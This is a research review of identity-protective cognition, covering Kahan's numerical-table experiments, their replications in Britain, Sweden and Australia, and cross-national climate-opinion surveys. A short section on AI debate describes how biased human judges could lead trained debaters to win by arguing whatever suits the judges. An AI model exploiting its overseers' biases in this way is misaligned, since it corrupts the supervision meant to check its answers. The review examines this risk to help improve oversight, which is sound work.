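# Identity-protective cognition outside the United States, and what it means for international judges of AI debate

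## What identity-protective cognition is and why its evidence is mostly American

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence in the way that best protects one's standing in a group that matters to one's identity. The group may be a political party, a church, an ethnic community, or people who share a view of how to live. The idea came from social psychology, and Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made it a leading explanation of why Americans keep disagreeing about factual questions, such as whether humans are warming the planet or whether gun laws cut crime, even though anyone can look up the evidence. Most of the experiments supporting this explanation have used American participants. It is therefore unclear whether identity-protective cognition describes people in general or mainly people who live with two hostile parties. The answer matters to anyone who asks people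 from several countries to weigh evidence and give a verdict.

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that it makes sense for individuals to read evidence the way their group does. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong about the science does that citizen no harm, but disagreeing with friends and neighbours can mean losing their trust, a good reputation and even work. A society in which everybody reasons this way will be slow to agree about real dangers. They also think the conditions for this are rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. People have a reason to protect themselves from the answer to a factual question only when their position on it has become a sign of group membership, and which questions take on that role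 presumably depends on each country's political history.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Identity-protective cognition is the kind in which that wish comes from belonging to a group. Motivated reasoning can also occur when nobody's standing in a group is at stake. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy and would rather not believe it. The paper adds that being a coffee drinker may be part of how someone sees themselves, so the border between the two is not sharp.

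Researchers usually use party or ideology as a stand-in for group belonging. Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideology, since "only very odd people spend a lot of time thinking about politics". Most people care instead about those around them, who tend to share values that happen to be associated with a political side.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment on the theory asked people to read a small table. In the spring of 2013 Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning the ability and the inclination to reason with numbers, and then described a study that they had made up. For some participants the study was about a new cream for skin rashes, and the results looked like this:

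| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

In the table, 223 of the 298 people who used the cream got better (74.8%), compared with 107 of the 128 who did not use it (83.6%), so users were less likely to improve. The table can suggest the opposite because 223 is its largest number, about three times the 75 users who got worse and twice the 107 non-users who got better. The first comparison ignores the people who went without the cream, and the second ignores how many people were in each group.

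Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the results favored the cream. The rest saw a table about gun control. Its rows were cities that had or had not banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns, and its columns counted the cities where crime fell or rose the following year. This table also came in two versions with the headings swapped. Each participant saw only one table. The arithmetic is the same in all four tables, so a political split that appears with the gun ban but not with the skin cream must have something to do with the topic.

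Evidence is congenial to a judge if, read correctly, it supports the position of the judge's group, and uncongenial otherwise. For example, a table that links gun bans to falling crime is congenial to a liberal Democrat and uncongenial to a conservative Republican.

The task was hard, and 59% of the participants got it wrong. With the skin cream, numeracy helped and politics made no difference, and 75% of the top tenth for numeracy chose the right answer. With the gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth did, and the mistakes varied with participants' politics. In Kahan and colleagues' statistical model, partisans with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table supported their side than when it contradicted it. Among highly numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points. That 20-point difference made the paper famous, but its margin of error was wide, at 16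 points either way.

Skill with numbers can make the split worse because people have less reason to check an answer they like. In one version of the table, crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without a ban and rose in 21. At a glance, bans seem to work, but the correct reading is that they do not. A liberal who glances at the table gets a pleasing answer and stops there, however good at arithmetic. A conservative gets an unpleasant answer and has a reason to look again, and one who is good with numbers will find the error. In the model, when the correct answer suited their politics, high numeracy raised the chance of getting it by 21 points for conservatives and 32 points for liberals. When the correct answer did not suit their politics, the increases were 3 points and 11 points, and neither was clearly different from zero.

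The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that this mechanism involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning, since the conservative who checks the figures reasons correctly. Their point weakens the experiment as support for Kahan's theory. It is less reassuring for anyone who relies on the verdicts, because a person who stops checking whenever the answer is pleasant will still be wrong more often in one direction than in the other.

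### The same pattern without a motive

Two groups can read the same evidence, end up further apart, and contain nobody who was protecting anything. To see how, it helps to have Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In Bayes' theorem, the prior odds are what a person believed beforehand, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the weight of the evidence, meaning how much better it fits the claim than the alternative. The theorem doesn't specify how to determine that weight. Someone who wants the truth judges it by the quality of the evidence. Someone with confirmation bias judges it by what they already believe, and someone protecting an identity judges it by what their group would like to be true.

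Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study on whether humans are the main cause of global warming. All six agree that the study deserves a likelihood ratio of 3, so anyone new to it should multiply their odds by 3. Daphne, a Democrat, moves from odds of 0.5 to 1 (33%) to 1.5 to 1 (60%) and changes her mind. Rita, a Republican, moves from 0.01 to 1 (1%) to 0.03 to 1 (3%) and still thinks the claim is false. The other two Republicans had already taken the study into account, so they rightly keep the same odds. The Democrats' average rises from about 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%. An onlooker would see the parties move apart over the same evidence, even though nobody was biased.

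Confirmation bias is harder to separate from identity protection, because people who have spent years siding with their group will hold beliefs that match it. Kahan looks for cases where the effects of prior belief and group interest can be distinguished. One is an unfamiliar subject such as nanotechnology. Most people have no prior belief about its risks, yet experiments found that information about it split them along political lines. Researchers can also change what the evidence means for the group. People with strong free-market sympathies tend to doubt climate science, but they rated the evidence for warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that would spare industry from limits on emissions. Reading about geoengineering made the evidence less threatening to their group without changing their earlier beliefs.

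Distrust can also look like motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that someone who sincerely wants to be right but has little faith in climate scientists will discount a scientific report, just as someone acting out of loyalty would. They call this problem observational equivalence. They do not conclude that motivated reasoning is rare, only that it cannot be detected in most of the data on climate opinion. The difference matters because a distrustful reader might listen to a different messenger, while a loyal one would first need a reason to mind the conclusion less.

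The standard experiments do not fully isolate the motive to protect one's identity. In one common design, researchers keep a study's methods fixed and switch its conclusion. In another, they attach a party cue, which is information about which party or politician supports a claim. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that both designs change more than the motive. A new conclusion may also be less plausible given what the reader already believes, and a new endorser may be someone the reader has less reason to trust.

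Kahan's table is less open to the influence of prior belief than most tasks, since its right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about guns. But a person who is sure that bans reduce crime may still suspect a misreading when the table seems to show the opposite, and check again, without thinking of any group. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested this in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They gave the table to 2,355 Americans, spread over five political topics, and recorded each person's view beforehand. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political side, and 8.1 points more likely after adjusting for prior beliefs. Prior belief therefore does not seem to explain the whole effect, though a survey question will hardly capture everything a person believes about immigration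 or the police.

Other American results support the theory less. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used the table to test reasoning about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Among 1,114 participants, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever way the result pointed. On some topics, both parties found the result much easier to read correctly when it pointed one way than the other, as one would expect if people relied on shared beliefs.

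Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, test for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people receive information. Order should not matter to someone who is simply learning, but it should matter to someone with a side to protect, because knowing which side a proposal belongs to affects how they read whatever comes next. They showed Americans real ballot propositions together with party endorsements and reasons for or against. The endorsements had a large effect, more than twice that of a favourable reason, but the effect was no larger when they came first, which is what happens when people treat an endorsement as information. In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari dropped the parties and assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Those told to argue in favour became about 7% more likely to say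 they would vote for it than those told to argue against. The difference was nearly 12% among participants who knew their side before they read the information, so having to argue a case changed how people read the evidence, whereas a party label alone had not.

### Three claims that come apart

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three different findings as one.

An **identity gap** is a difference in belief between people of different political or social identities. Such gaps are easy to find in opinion surveys. As the example of Rita and Daphne shows, a gap is not by itself evidence of biased reasoning, because reading different newspapers would be enough to produce one.

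**Biased evaluation** means judging the same evidence differently depending on whether its conclusion suits one's group. To detect it, researchers have to hold the evidence fixed and vary which group its conclusion favours, as in the gun-ban table.

The **sophistication effect** is the claim that identity divides people more when they are more numerate, reflective or educated. The survey version is that the gap in beliefs is widest among the most educated, and the experimental version is that they evaluate evidence with the most bias. The survey version could be true simply because educated people follow politics more closely and are more likely to know what their side thinks.

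Any of these can hold in a country without the others. During the pandemic, Americans showed a gap without measurable bias. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) found in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* that conservative Americans saw less risk in the virus and held more false beliefs about it, yet Maguire and colleagues found no partisan slant when Americans read tables on the subject. Biased evaluation can also occur without a gap, at least for a while. Before the nanotechnology experiments there was hardly any disagreement, but participants still read the new information along political lines.

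Stagnaro and colleagues found biased evaluation but no sophistication effect. Numeracy helped people read the table by about the same amount whether the right answer suited their side (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110). On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the pattern tended in the opposite direction from his. The less numerate half did 19 points better when the answer was congenial, and the more numerate half did 2 points better, although the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, likewise found that more analytic Americans ended up closer to the belief that unbiased updating would have produced.

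The American record on the sophistication effect is mixed. In 2020, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, listed several successful replications in the United States, including one with 1,596 participants by Kahan and Peters themselves. Three years later, Stagnaro and colleagues counted only one success by an independent team, in Australia, along with half a dozen failures and a few mixed results. Their own study deserves more weight than most of these because it was twice the size of the original and used a probability sample, which Kahan had said a fair test required. Because the effect appears inconsistently in the United States, failing to find it in another country is weak evidence about that country.

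### Why Americans may be a special case

According to Connor and colleagues, all but one of the studies of the numeracy effect until 2020 had used participants from the United States. There are several reasons to suspect that Americans are atypical in the respects that matter, so the findings may not hold elsewhere.

The most obvious difference between the United States and many other democracies is the number of parties. In a multiparty system, such as the Netherlands or Sweden, more than two parties regularly win seats, and they often govern in coalition. An American who concedes a point to the other party is helping their own party's only serious rival. Dutch voters have several parties with views close to their own, some of them past or future coalition partners of the party they support, so conceding a point to one of them may have few consequences.

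Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards other parties. It is strong in the United States. If the theory of identity-protective cognition is right, it should raise the stakes of every contested fact, because people who break with their party would be penalized by members who dislike the other side. Researchers can measure affective polarization in many countries, so this prediction can be tested.

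American divisions also line up with one another. A cleavage is a lasting social division around which political conflict is organised, such as class, religion, ethnicity or region. Where cleavages cross, a person may side with one group on taxes and another on religion, so no single group shares all of that person's opinions. In the American experiment, Kahan and colleagues combined a question about party with one about ideology into a single reliable scale running from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. When they replaced that scale with cultural worldviews (how much people favour hierarchy over equality, and the individual over the community), the results followed the same pattern and were stronger. The two measures don't match perfectly, and Kahan and colleagues note that Americans with strong worldviews are often not strong partisans. Still, a single dividing line accounts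 for much of American political disagreement. Connor and colleagues expected it to account for less in Western Europe, and measured the two worldviews separately there.

Lastly, the issues that signal group identity differ between countries. Gun control divides Americans by party but, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, is far less prominent in many other countries. A Swede who reads the gun-ban table without bias may be free of identity-protective cognition, or may just not care about guns.

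None of this is evidence that the United States is exceptional, though it makes the idea plausible. Other countries also have bitter politics, and identities that matter more to people than party does.

### What it takes to show that two countries differ

A significant result in an American study and a non-significant one in a study from another country do not show that the two countries differ. Suppose that a congenial answer raises accuracy by 10 points in country A and by 5 points in country B, each with a margin of error of 8 points. The result for A is significant because its range, 2 to 18, excludes zero, while the result for B is not significant because its range, −3 to 13, includes zero. But the difference between the countries is 5 points, with a margin of error of √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. The true difference could be anything from −6 to 16 points, so the bias might even be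 a little stronger in B.

A claim that two countries differ therefore needs an estimate of the difference itself, with its own margin of error, based on the same study design in both places. If one team recruits from a national panel and another from students, or if they word the question differently, those choices might also explain the gap between their results. Pennycook and colleagues made a proper comparison. On one day in March 2020, they ran the same survey through the same polling firm with 689 people in the United States, 642 in Britain and 644 in Canada. The match was still imperfect, because the firm could balance the American and British samples by age, sex and ethnicity but not the Canadian one.

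Researchers who repeat an experiment on biased evaluation outside the United States must choose which issue to use. If they keep the gun-ban table, the task stays the same, but few participants have an identity to protect on gun control, which removes the motive for bias. If they switch to a locally divisive issue, such as immigration, they restore the motive but change the topic along with the country. Connor and colleagues made that switch and got a somewhat different result from Kahan's, but they could not say whether the people or the issue had made the difference. The best available answer is probably to use several issues in every country and to measure, rather than assume, how far each one divides the public.

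### Judges in AI debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. This method of supervision is meant for situations where the systems know more than the people in charge of them, since a judge who could never work out the answer alone may still notice which argument fails under criticism. In many experiments the judges have no special knowledge of the subject, and online recruitment can draw them from many countries. The method relies on the judge to give each side's evidence its proper weight. Suppose the question is whether a stricter border policy reduced crime, and one answer is the one the judge's party has always given. A judge who checks the figures against that answer more severely than the figures for it will choose it too often. If developers then train the systems on such verdicts, they reward whatever suits the judges. How serious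 this danger is depends on which of the American findings hold in other countries. Little and Nunnari offer some reassurance, since in a debate the AI systems argue and the judge only evaluates, but they too tested Americans.

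## The numerical evidence task in Britain, Sweden and Australia

Researchers have used versions of the gun-ban table in Britain, Sweden and Australia, replacing gun control with immigration, gender quotas, Muslim prayer rooms and climate policy. In all of these experiments, people read the numbers better when the right answer suited their own views, though the bias ranged from barely visible to very large. Only the Australian experiment clearly found the sophistication effect, and that experiment was small and had trouble with its skin-cream control.

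### A border policy, mostly in Britain

Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people registered as British or Dutch on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had planned for 1,600 but ran out of money. Some participants saw a table about a stricter entrance policy that only some border officers had applied. It counted the recent immigrants who had become more or less radicalized with and without the policy. Other participants saw the skin cream table. The researchers used the two worldview scales, hierarchy and individualism, instead of asking about party. They expected egalitarian and community-minded people to read the immigration table better when it showed that the strict policy had backfired, and hierarchical and individualistic people to read it better when it showed that the policy had worked.

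Biased evaluation would show up here as a three-way interaction, in which the effect of worldview on accuracy depends on which way the result points, and depends on it more for border policy than for skin cream. Connor and colleagues found this interaction on both scales (p = 0.03 for hierarchy and 0.04 for individualism, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). Egalitarians generally read the tables more accurately, but they did worse, and people who favoured hierarchy did better, when the table showed that strict checks had reduced radicalization. Egalitarians also scored higher on numeracy, but numeracy alone can't explain the pattern, because it should have helped them with every version of the table.

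But the evidence is thin. Each standard deviation higher on the hierarchy scale roughly halved a person's odds of reading the table correctly when the policy had backfired, relative to when it had worked, after adjusting for the skin-cream results (an odds ratio of 0.5). The margin of error runs from about 0.3, which would be a very large bias, to about 0.9, which would be hardly any. The second scale isn't independent confirmation either, because the same 746 people read the same tables.

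Before seeing any numbers, every participant also had to spend about ten minutes on research, either with a search method of their choice or on rbutr, a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. Connor and colleagues hoped that the research would make people think more critically, and they found no difference between the two methods. The border-policy group had to look up whether immigrants harm communities or pose a security risk, while the skin-cream group read about medical treatments. Reading about immigration just before seeing the political table may have increased or reduced people's bias, and there is no way to tell which without a group that skipped the research. The research doesn't seem to have made participants better at the task, since 43% of all answers were right, against 41% in the American original.

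The paper's title describes the sample as Western European, but 68% of the participants were British, 2% (about 15 people) were Dutch, and 28% gave no nationality. The experiment therefore provides evidence mainly about Britain, where Labour and the Conservatives have long taken turns in government, and very little about multiparty countries. Connor and colleagues had no American group, so their results cannot show that the British differ from Americans.

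### Refugees and crime in Sweden

Sweden is a much better test. It had eight parties in parliament in December 2016, when researchers gave 1,015 Swedish adults a table about refugees and crime. The sample matched the population on age and sex but was better educated. The table showed how many Norwegian communities had seen crime rise or fall over five years, with separate counts for those that had taken in refugees and those that had not. The researchers chose Norway so that people would use the numbers instead of what they thought they knew about Sweden. Each participant saw one refugee table and one skin-cream table, at different points in a longer survey.

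The measure of identity was a question about whether people saw themselves more as "Swedes" or as "world citizens", on a seven-point scale. About 38% leaned towards Swede and 40% towards world citizen. The main analysis left out the remaining fifth, who had chosen the midpoint. These are the shares who read the refugee table correctly:

| | Crime rose where refugees came | Crime fell where refugees came |
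|---|---|---|
| Nationally oriented ("Swedes") | 69.3% | 42.1% |
| Globally oriented ("world citizens") | 50.5% | 62.1% |

The two groups did about equally well on the skin cream problem. On the refugee problem, each group did better when the correct answer suited its views, by 27 points for the nationally oriented and 12 points for the globally oriented. This difference could mean that the nationally oriented were more biased, but the four scores fit just as well with everyone finding the "crime rose" version about 8 points easier. That would widen the gap for the nationally oriented and narrow it for the globally oriented, and removing the effect leaves both with an advantage of about 19 points.

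Nineteen points is twice the bias of 9.3 points that Stagnaro and colleagues measured in the United States, but this does not show that Swedes are twice as biased, because the topics differed and the Swedish analysis dropped everyone in the middle of the scale. The gap between the groups depended greatly on how strongly people identified. It grew to between 31 and 34 points among those who chose the two most extreme points at either end of the scale, and was not statistically significant among those who leaned only slightly either way.

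Party affiliation played little part in this experiment. The researchers asked Swedes whether they were oriented towards the nation or the world because, in their view, refugee policy did not divide Swedes neatly into left and right. Among supporters of the Moderate Party, the main centre-right party, about 85% called themselves right-wing, but only 51% were nationally oriented. When the researchers sorted people by left and right instead, the results were broadly the same but weaker. Biased evaluation therefore doesn't require a two-party system. The experiment didn't test whether Swedes would misinterpret the numbers to protect a party.

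The measure also has a weakness, because it comes close to asking for an opinion on refugee policy. The survey defined a world citizen as someone who thinks we share a responsibility to help everybody, whatever their nationality, and a Swede as someone who thinks Swedes should have some privileges and a stronger claim on help. People who chose "Swede" may already have been more inclined to believe that refugees bring crime, and the analysis adjusted for age, sex and education but not for prior beliefs. Moving the story to Norway would help only if people did not apply their beliefs about refugees in Sweden to refugees in Norway.

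Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) found the bias again in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, which repeated the refugee task with 1,211 Swedes, including 203 students from a pilot study. They added a second topic, gender quotas in hiring, and asked people whether they cared more about equality in the labour market or about companies' freedom to choose. In the refugee table, crime had fallen, and the nationally oriented were 14 points less likely than the others to see it. In the quota table, companies with quotas had performed worse, and people who put equality first were 13 points less likely to see that. So the bias appeared on both sides of politics. However, the researchers used only one version of each table, so they could not check whether the gap reversed when the correct answer did. It is some reassurance that all the groups read the skin-cream table about equally well.

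### Prayer rooms and carbon rules

Two later papers used British participants, although neither research team was British. For *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) wrote a table showing how many German towns had seen support for Islamic extremism go up or down, among those that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms and those that had not. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and none was Muslim. The researchers measured identity with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attachment to tradition and support for strict authority. Their main analyses compared only people who scored at least one standard deviation above or below the average, which left 323 of the 974 participants in the first experiment and 317 of the 1,004 in the second.

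The bias was large between these extremes. In the second experiment, high scorers read the table correctly 64% of the time when it showed that prayer rooms had increased extremism and 31% of the time when it showed that they had reduced it. For low scorers, the figures were 47% and 66%. The first experiment produced a similar pattern, but the two groups also differed on the skin-cream table, which is supposed to be neutral. Each percentage is based on roughly 40 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, and the difference among low scorers in the second experiment was not significant on its own. The overall pattern was significant in both experiments. Gustafsson and colleagues also report that it largely held when they sorted people by left and right or by Labour and Conservative, which links the bias to party more closely than any result from the Swedish experiments does.

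By contrast, British participants showed hardly any bias when the subject was carbon dioxide. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, gave each person two made-up studies of stricter emissions rules, one in which the rules had worked and one in which they had backfired. The two studies' tables mirrored each other, so an unbiased reader should have been equally firm about both on the six-point answer scale. The correlation between the difference in firmness and people's existing support for such rules was 0.09 among 556 participants and 0.11 among 1,198 in a second study. People's attitudes therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in that difference.

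Seeing both tables may have helped people notice that the results were opposite, which would shrink the bias. But an earlier experiment of the same design, on mask mandates during the pandemic, found a correlation of 0.34, so the method can detect a larger bias. People who disliked the rules read the tables a little differently from people who liked them, but this bias had no significant relation to whether they were on the left or the right, which matters more for the theory than its size. The bias may be motivated reasoning or just the influence of prior belief, but there is little reason to call it identity-protective cognition.

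### Less time and less arithmetic

Hurrying people should reduce the bias if they misread a table because they work hard at explaining away an unwelcome result, but increase it if they misread the table because they go with their first feeling. Strömbäck and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants 45 seconds for each table. The typical response time fell from 56 seconds to 32, and accuracy fell by about 18 points on refugees and 7 or 8 points on quotas. The gap between the two sides became slightly smaller, if it changed at all, but not by enough to rule out chance.

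Gustafsson and colleagues instead made the task easier. In their first experiment, everyone tried the task once, then saw the same table again with a paragraph that worked through the calculation, including the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only a little. In the second experiment, they printed the percentages inside the table, next to the original numbers. High scorers on the authoritarianism scale read the uncongenial version correctly 62% of the time, up from 31%, while their score on the congenial version stayed at 64%. Low scorers improved on both versions, and the gap between their scores on the two versions narrowed from 19 points to 13.

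A second look at the same problem might have helped even without the percentages, and the experiment had no unaided group to measure how much. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole change, though, since the first experiment also gave people a second look and had a much smaller effect. The difference seems to be how much of the work people still had to do themselves. A paragraph of arithmetic is easy to skip, and Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many people skipped it. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate because a debater can simply state the two percentages, although its opponent can still point to the biggest number in the table.

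### Whether numeracy makes the bias worse

A sophistication effect would have appeared in Connor and colleagues' experiment as a four-way interaction between topic, direction of the result, worldview and numeracy, but they found no sign of one (p = 0.72 on the hierarchy scale and 0.87 on the individualism scale). They still write that they reproduced the "motivated numeracy effect", while Stagnaro and colleagues list the experiment among the failures to replicate. These descriptions are compatible because the first refers to biased evaluation and the second to the sophistication effect.

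Connor and colleagues found no sophistication effect in Britain, but their result is also compatible with a moderate one. Simulations they ran afterwards showed that a sample of their size could reliably detect only an effect that raised the model's pseudo r-squared, a rough measure of how well a model accounts for people's answers, by about 0.0083. The bias they did find raised it by 0.005 on one scale and 0.004 on the other, so they could have counted on detecting a sophistication effect only if it was nearly twice as large as the bias it was supposed to amplify. Their numeracy test was also rather easy. People got 5.4 of the seven questions right on average, so anyone above the average had answered six or seven correctly, and the test could not distinguish good numeracy from very good numeracy.

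The 2016 Swedish experiment gave some evidence against the effect. More numerate people generally read the tables better, whatever the topic. When the table showed that crime had risen, nationally oriented people's lead over globally oriented people shrank by about 4 points with each additional numeracy question answered correctly. This result fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), but it was clear when the researchers used the full seven-point identity scale instead of two groups. When the table showed that crime had fallen, numeracy made no detectable difference to the gap in the main analysis (p = 0.85). The researchers took this as suggestive evidence that numeracy protects people from bias, which is about right because only one of the two versions gave a clear result.

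Strömbäck and colleagues concluded that numeracy reduced the bias on refugees and increased it on gender quotas. Their estimates point that way, but neither change was statistically significant, even at the 10% level. Each step towards "Swede" on the six-point identity scale lowered the chance of a correct answer about refugees by 7.8 percentage points for someone with no numeracy questions right, and by 2.2 for someone with all seven right. On quotas, each step towards equality lowered the chance by 1.8 points at the lowest numeracy score and 6.7 at the highest. The paper's plot of the raw answers on quotas shows a gap that stays about the same at every level of numeracy. Numeracy may affect the bias differently on different topics, which would explain much of the confusion in this field, but these data don't establish it.

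In Britain, Gustafsson and colleagues found no sophistication effect, but highly numerate people lost much of their advantage on the political table. In the first experiment, they got 89% of answers right on the skin cream table and 68% on the prayer room table, while people with low numeracy did about equally badly on both. The second experiment found a weaker version of the same pattern. Political topics therefore seem to make able people careless without pushing them further towards their own side than anyone else. Hutmacher and colleagues found that numerate people were better at noticing that the two emissions tables had opposite results, but their attitudes influenced their answers about as much as other people's did. The first of their two studies left some doubt about this (p = 0.07), but the larger one found no sign of an effect (p = 0.91).

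Australia is the exception. Shortly before the 2019 federal election, Nurse and Grant recruited 252 people who intended to vote for the Greens, a left-wing environmental party, and 252 who intended to vote for One Nation, a right-wing populist party. Their table was about whether closing coal-fired power stations would cut local carbon dioxide emissions by at least 30%. Grant described the results in *We asked people to do climate change maths*, an article in The Canberra Times. Participants read the skin cream table correctly 48% of the time. Only 27% of One Nation voters read the emissions table correctly when it showed that closures cut emissions, and only 37% of Greens voters did when it showed that closures did not. The gap was widest among the numerate. When closures cut emissions, a One Nation voter who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly was only 5% as likely to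 read the table correctly as a Greens voter with the same score.

That last, startling figure should not carry much weight. If the 504 participants were spread evenly over two parties and four tables, each combination would have 63 people, and only some of them would have scored exactly seven. Nurse and Grant cite an estimate that a replication needs at least 1,036 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect. When a study is too small, its statistically significant results tend to be exaggerated, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. One Nation voters also seemed to show a political bias on one of the two skin-cream tables, even though it was about a rash. Nurse and Grant thought this might be a fluke and used only the other skin-cream table for the rest of their analysis. That may have been reasonable, but they made the choice after seeing the data,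 and the size of the effect could depend on it.

Nurse and Grant studied Greens and One Nation supporters, who stand about as far apart on climate as Australians get. Neither party is one of the two large blocs that form the country's governments. In Sweden, the bias grew by more than half when the researchers compared only people with strong identities. Nurse and Grant started with such people, so their experiment is good evidence that the bias exists in Australia but poor evidence of how common it is there.

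Stagnaro and colleagues did not find the sophistication effect in Americans either, so its absence in Britain and Sweden does not necessarily reflect a difference between countries. The table below gives the results by country.

| Country | Topic | Identity measure | Biased evaluation | Sophistication effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Britain (Connor and colleagues) | Border policy and radicalization | Two worldview scales | Found, on thin evidence | Not found, in a sample too small to rule it out |
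| Sweden, 2016 | Refugees and crime | "Swede" or "world citizen" | Found | Not found, with some sign of the reverse |
| Sweden, 2018–19 (Strömbäck and colleagues) | Refugees and crime; gender quotas | "Swede" or "world citizen"; equality or free choice | Found on both topics | Not clearly found on either topic |
| Britain (Gustafsson and colleagues) | Prayer rooms and extremism | Authoritarianism scale | Found | Not found |
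| Britain (Hutmacher and colleagues) | Rules on carbon emissions | Attitude to the rules, not a group identity | Very small, and unrelated to left and right | Not found |
| Australia (Nurse and Grant) | Closing coal-fired power stations | Greens or One Nation vote | Found | Found, in a small sample |

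## Political identity and beliefs about climate change across countries

Researchers have run experiments with the numerical table in only a handful of countries, but they have run surveys about climate change in dozens. The surveys measure identity gaps, which are simpler than biased evaluation. In most countries the gap is much smaller than in the United States. If the theory of identity-protective cognition is right, bias over climate change should be weaker in those countries too.

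### One questionnaire in 25 places

In the spring of 2016, three psychologists at the University of Queensland surveyed 5,323 people online in 24 countries and Hong Kong. They asked whether climate change had natural or human causes, and rated people as more sceptical the more they attributed it to natural causes. Only 1.5% denied that the climate was changing, and 72% thought humans were mainly or entirely responsible.

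The psychologists compared these answers with five measures of ideology. Participants placed themselves on a left-right scale and a liberal-conservative scale. They also answered questions about Kahan's two worldviews, hierarchy and individualism, and rated four conspiracy theories, including ones about the death of Princess Diana and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The table gives the correlation between scepticism and each of the two political scales for some of the countries, with 95% margins of error in brackets. A positive number means people on the right, or conservatives, were more sceptical.

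| | Left–right | Liberal–conservative |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.57) | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.48) |
| Australia | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.45) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.27) |
| Canada | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.32) | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.43) |
| Sweden | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.25) | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.20) |
| Britain | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.25) | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.23) |
| Germany | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) |
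| India | −0.20 (−0.37 to −0.04) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| All 25 samples | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |

A person's place on the left–right scale accounted for about 19% of the variation in climate scepticism in the United States and 1% in Sweden, calculated by squaring the correlations. The United States had the highest correlation on all five measures, and it was the only country where all five were statistically significant. Australia had the next most, with three significant correlations. In India, people on the right were less sceptical than people on the left.

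### Small samples and small gaps

The psychologists found no significant link in about three-quarters of the cases, and concluded that nothing in conservatism itself leads people to reject climate science. The null results for individual countries are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. The survey had about 200 people per country, or closer to 160 after the psychologists dropped those who failed an attention check. With 160 people, the margin of error on a small correlation is roughly ±0.15 (1.96/√160).

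If the true left–right correlation were 0.10 everywhere outside the United States, a sample of 160 would detect it only about one time in four, so around 18 of the other 24 places would show no significant correlation. The actual number was close to that. Chance doesn't explain everything, because Australia and India are both too far from 0.10, but the survey can't distinguish a country with a weak correlation from a country with none. The evidence for a contrast with the United States is stronger. The American correlation is 0.34 higher than the Swedish one, with a margin of error of about 0.20.

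Larger surveys suggest that the small gap is real. *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 44,387 people in 22 European countries and Israel. The data came from the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of the population face to face. People further to the right were less inclined to blame humans for climate change. The correlation was −0.10, almost exactly the size of the Queensland average, and is negative because higher scores here mean more acceptance. The right was also less worried about climate change in most countries, though less clearly so in the formerly communist ones. In Italy and a few of the formerly communist countries, the right was if anything more worried.

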